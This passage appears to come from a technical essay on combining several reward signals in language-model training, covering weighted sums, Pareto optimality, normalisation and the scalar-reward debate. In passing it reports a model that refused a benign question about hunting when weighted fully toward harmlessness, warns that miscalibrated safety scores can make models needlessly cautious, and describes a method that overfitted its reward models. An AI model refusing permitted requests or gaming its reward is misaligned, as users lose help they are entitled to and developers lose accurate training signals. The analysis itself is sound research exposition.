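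A limit on cost usually applies to the average over responses, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that this is true of its own method. With a limit of 0, one response with a cost of 9 is acceptable if nine others each have a cost of −1. Comparisons determine costs only up to a constant for each prompt, so setting the zero point requires other information.

When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it multiplied two scores to get the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward as $r=h\cdot s$, where $h$ is the response's helpfulness and $s$ its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe response gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. A safe response can get a high reward by answering fully or, if that would break the policy, by declining clearly and suggesting alternatives. Earlier training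 had taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend.

The researchers compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made responses safer when a request could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and left safety about the same for clearly benign or malicious requests. They also report a substantial gain in helpfulness, but they measured it only on responses they had graded as safe, so the two models' averages may cover different prompts.

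A fourth approach leaves the trade-off to the user. Early versions trained one model for each list of weights, or merged a few specialised models. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single model, MAESTRO, that takes the weights in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, they sample weights, collect a response and reward it by the weighted sum of the components. They also shift the sampling towards the weights that currently give the model the lowest reward, because a fixed distribution can leave the model poorly trained on some trade-offs.

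Training MAESTRO with LLaMA-2-7B as the base model took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separately trained models. MAESTRO also had the largest *hypervolume*, a measure of how much of the space of scores a set of policies dominates, on all three pairs of objectives tested. When a user asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some if all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about licences if the weights were equal, and refused to answer if all the weight was on harmlessness.

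The evidence is mixed on whether prompts alone are enough. Lee and colleagues found that putting weights in the prompt of the untrained model barely changed its responses. *MATO* (2026) reports that some prompt-based methods score well overall but respond unevenly to changes in the weights, while trained models respond smoothly but generally score lower.

### What weighted sums can reach

There is a good mathematical reason for using weighted sums. Let $J(\pi)$ be the list of a policy's expected utilities, one for each component. If we toss a biased coin before each task and run policy $\pi$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi'$ otherwise, the expected utilities are

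$$\alpha J(\pi)+(1-\alpha)J(\pi').$$

The achievable lists therefore form a convex set $V$, because it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Now take a Pareto-optimal policy with the list $v$. The lists that are higher than $v$ in every component also form a convex set, and it doesn't overlap with $V$. We can separate two such sets by a plane, which gives weights $w$, not all zero, with

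$$w\cdot v' \le w\cdot z$$

for every $v'$ in $V$ and every $z$ above $v$. No weight is negative, since $z$ can rise without limit in any component. Letting $z$ approach $v$, we get $w\cdot v' \le w\cdot v$. So every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. With finitely many trajectories, $V$ has finitely many corners, and we can choose weights that are all positive.

Conversely, a policy that maximises a weighted sum of the components, with every weight positive, is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, the policy may give up some of that component without gaining any of the others.

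The argument depends on randomisation. Suppose a chatbot can give the bereaved woman who asked about aspirin an accurate but cold answer with utilities $(1,0)$, a kind but vague one with $(0,1)$, or a balanced one with $(0.4,0.4)$. None is better than another. But for any weights that add up to 1, the balanced answer scores 0.4 and one of the first two scores at least 0.5, so no weighted sum selects the balanced answer. The theorem still holds, because tossing a coin between the first two answers gives $(0.5,0.5)$ on average, so the balanced answer is not Pareto-optimal once randomisation is allowed. But each user gets only one answer, and the woman may well prefer the balanced one to a coin toss.

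If the balanced answer had utilities $(0.6,0.6)$, the order of the three answers would be the same, but a weighted sum would select it whenever the first weight was between 0.4 and 0.6. The utility values, which the order doesn't determine, therefore affect whether training can ever produce the balanced answer.

Combining the components non-linearly can avoid this. For example, the product of the two utilities is 0 for the extreme answers and 0.16 for the balanced one. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that can follow any of several increasing non-linear functions. *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues) keeps the weighted sum but adds a penalty that can help find trade-offs a weighted sum would miss.

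Maximizing the expected product of helpfulness and safety scores can select a policy with lower averages on both. Suppose one chatbot scores 1 on both half of the time and 0 on both otherwise, while another always scores 0.6 on both. The first has an expected product of 0.5 and the second 0.36, although the second is more helpful and safer on average. The order of outcomes alone doesn't rank these two policies.

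Weights are also a coarse control when $V$ has sharp corners, because a wide range of weights then selects the same policy. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, but the share of overlong answers on AIME hardly changed until they lowered it to 0.25, when the share clearly rose. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to learn.

Their results suggest another explanation. Of the two models trained with GDPO, the one that always earned the length reward solved 4.6 percentage points fewer problems but kept to the limit 12.1 points more often. It therefore has the higher weighted sum whenever the weight on length is above $4.6/12.1$, or about 0.38. If these were the only two policies available, maximising the weighted sum would select it at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. This is only a rough check, because the training problems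 were different and GDPO applies the weights after normalising the rewards.

### Weights and scales

A weight has no definite meaning until we fix the scale of its component. Suppose answer $A$ has utilities $(3,1)$ and answer $B$ has $(1,2)$. With equal weights, $A$ wins 4 to 3. If we stretch the second component so that its value 2 becomes 10 and its value 1 stays the same, $B$ has $(1,10)$ and wins 11 to 4. The stretch doesn't change the partial preference, since $A$ is still higher in the first component and $B$ in the second.

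If we multiply a component by a constant, we can compensate by dividing its weight by the same constant, so *CorrGRPO* (2026) treats fixed weights as part of the rewards. But if we stretch a component nonlinearly, changing the weights may not compensate. For example, no weights select the balanced answer when its values are 0.4, but some do when they are 0.6.

Developers often normalise the rewards to make their scales comparable. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation in the group, as GDPO does, removes the effect of its unit. But the comparison between two responses then depends on the others in the group. With equal weights, $A$'s advantage exceeds $B$'s by

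$$\frac{2}{s_1}-\frac{1}{s_2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. If the third response in the group is $(7,1)$, this difference is about −1.1 and training favours $B$ over $A$. If it is $(2,7)$, the difference is about 1.7 and training favours $A$. Nothing about $A$ or $B$ has changed.

Ranks are more robust, because increasing transformations of a component don't change them. Lee and colleagues use smoothed ranks to decide which weights to train on, and Cheng and colleagues use percentiles to choose among their functions. But ranks still depend on which responses are in the sample. MAESTRO's policy also learns from the unranked rewards, so the meaning of "80% harmless" depends on the scales of the reward models. If differences in helpfulness are typically five times as large as differences in harmlessness, equal weights have the same effect as weights of 17% on harmlessness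 and 83% on helpfulness would have if both were on a common scale.

### What the existence theorem leaves to assumption

The theorem supports one part of this practice. As we saw when comparing policies, if the components form a compatible utility, maximising a sum of them with positive weights never selects a strictly dominated policy. The weights therefore matter only where the preference order leaves the choice open, so a developer can't make a definite mistake by choosing them badly. But the theorem guarantees only that some compatible utility exists, and training practice makes at least five further assumptions.

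Using the named qualities as the components requires a rater to consider one response at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every named quality. The length reward of Liu and colleagues did not meet this condition. The developers presumably saw no value in a short wrong answer, but the reward gave credit for its brevity, and accuracy on AIME fell below its original level. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers gives wrong answers a score of 0, long correct answers 1 and short correct answers 2. With this change, accuracy rose under both training methods. The problem was the component itself, and correcting it worked better than changing its weight.

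Humour, one of the qualities in MAESTRO's tests, is another doubtful component. Adding a joke to the answer for the bereaved woman could raise its humour score without lowering its accuracy, but she would be unlikely to prefer it. A developer can test for such failures by showing raters pairs in which one response scores higher on every component. If raters often prefer the other response, changing the weights won't help, because every positively weighted sum ranks the higher-scoring response first.

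A reward model can measure a sensible quality badly. The refusal to name animals that people may hunt suggests that the harmlessness model rewarded refusing more than avoiding harm. When Lee and colleagues scored existing responses with reward models they hadn't used in training, MAESTRO kept its lead, but the older method Rewards-in-Context did much worse. They conclude that the older method had fitted the particular reward models rather than the qualities those models were meant to measure.

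**The sizes of the differences between scores matter.** OpenAI's reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. Suppose a fully helpful response has a minor policy violation and a safety score of 0.8. Its reward is 0.8, so it beats a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.7. If the grader had given the same violation a safety score of 0.6, the safe response would win. Both safety scores place the violation between full compliance and a severe breach, so ranking violations by severity doesn't determine which score is correct. If the chosen scores are wrong, training may accept violations that the policy's writers would have rejected, or make the model needlessly cautious.

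Preferences over lotteries could justify the sizes of the differences within each component. Developers would have to ask, for example, whether a guaranteed minor violation is better than a 20% risk of a severe one. The systems described here instead rely on graders' scores or on comparisons between definite responses.

Most systems trained with several rewards use two or three, which may be too few to represent a rater's preferences. Representing a preference among $N$ outcomes can require up to $N/2$ components, and preferences over lotteries can require infinitely many. With too few components, the utility has to rank some pairs that the rater left unranked or contradict some of her preferences. Training then treats a change she never endorsed as an improvement.

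The cost of training gives developers a reason to use few components, regardless of how many are needed to represent the preference. If weights vary in steps of 10%, there are 11 possible lists of weights for two components, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Developers can avoid training a separate copy of the model for each list by putting the weights in the prompt, but the model still has to learn how to respond to all of them.

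**Rewards for single steps add up.** This assumption matters only for agents that take several steps. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents with a reward equal to the final answer's score plus 0.25 times a score for accumulated progress in finding relevant documents. Both scores range from 0 to 1, so a perfect answer always gets a higher total than one that scores 0. But an answer that scores 0.5 after a perfect search gets 0.75, which is more than an answer that scores 0.7 with no credit for the search.

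If finding documents is valuable only because it leads to better answers, the reward ranks these two attempts wrongly. The researchers checked for this risk before choosing the coefficient, by counting how often each value they considered reversed the order of 2,617 pairs of attempts whose answers had different scores. The bonus also gives the agent something to learn from when all its answers to a question score the same. So a developer may reasonably accept some reversals in exchange for faster learning, but the preference order doesn't determine how many.

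The representation doesn't justify any particular choice of weights. If a rater can't rank the kind answer against the accurate one, none of her preferences supports one choice of weights over another, yet the policy applies the ranking implied by the chosen weights to every similar prompt. Using the same weights for every prompt also assumes that the trade-off is the same everywhere. A weight on kindness that suits a message of condolence may be far too high for a question about dosage.

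Some methods change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) reports that, with equal weights, the reward for correctness levelled off early while the reward for format was still changing, and proposes weights that adapt to the stage of training. Changing the weights can make learning more efficient, but the final policy may not maximise any weighted sum chosen in advance, so developers can't infer its trade-offs from the initial weights.

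### Is one scalar reward enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a *scalar* reward, meaning a single number, is enough. *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed that maximising reward can explain intelligence and the abilities associated with it. This goes further than Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns only goals. Peter Vamplew and co-authors replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), accepting that rewards matter but denying that a single number is sufficient. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley presented the objection to AI alignment researchers in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

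Silver and co-authors anticipated part of this when they wrote that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk and trade-offs over time. They saw learning with several objectives as a solution to special cases, and preferred the more general method of maximising one cumulative reward.

Defenders of scalar reward can add that an agent such as a chatbot still has to choose between two answers it can't rank, so it might as well have a score that ranks them. This is largely right for a single fixed policy. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, so developers who already know which trade-off they want lose little by using one number. They do lose some control when several policies tie for the highest sum, because the reward then doesn't distinguish the intended policy from the others.

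But a rater who has to pick an answer can choose one without preferring it. Suppose she firmly prefers $A^+$ to $A$, but picks $B$ over $A^+$ on Monday and $A$ over $B$ on Tuesday. If each choice expressed a preference, transitivity would make $A$ at least as good as $A^+$, contradicting her firm preference. There is no contradiction if she was only choosing between answers that her preferences don't rank.

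A person with a partial preference order can make a series of trades that leaves her worse off. If she has $A^+$, she may exchange it for $B$, which isn't worse, and then exchange $B$ for $A$, which is worse than $A^+$. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. This rule doesn't require her to rank $B$ against the other two, but it makes her choice depend on the past, since she may exchange $B$ for $A$ only if she never had $A^+$. A scalar reward can reproduce this behaviour only if the agent's state includes the options it gave up.

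Any behaviour maximises some scalar reward, because we can always give 1 point for exactly that behaviour and 0 for everything else. So if an agent's choices fit a scalar reward, we can infer little about whether its user had a complete ranking.

Keeping the components separate is most useful when the trade-off between them may change. If a developer stores only the sum of a response's scores, 4, she can't tell whether the scores were $(3,1)$, $(2,2)$ or $(1,3)$. If a user later asks for twice the weight on the second quality, the new total should be 5, 6 or 7 respectively. The developer can compute it from the separate scores, but if she kept only the sums, she would have to score every response again.

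Separate scores can also help a chatbot decide when to involve the user. If two responses both score $(2,2)$, the chatbot can send either. If they score $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, it could send both, or ask the user which quality matters more to her. All of these responses have the same sum, so summed scores would not distinguish the two cases.
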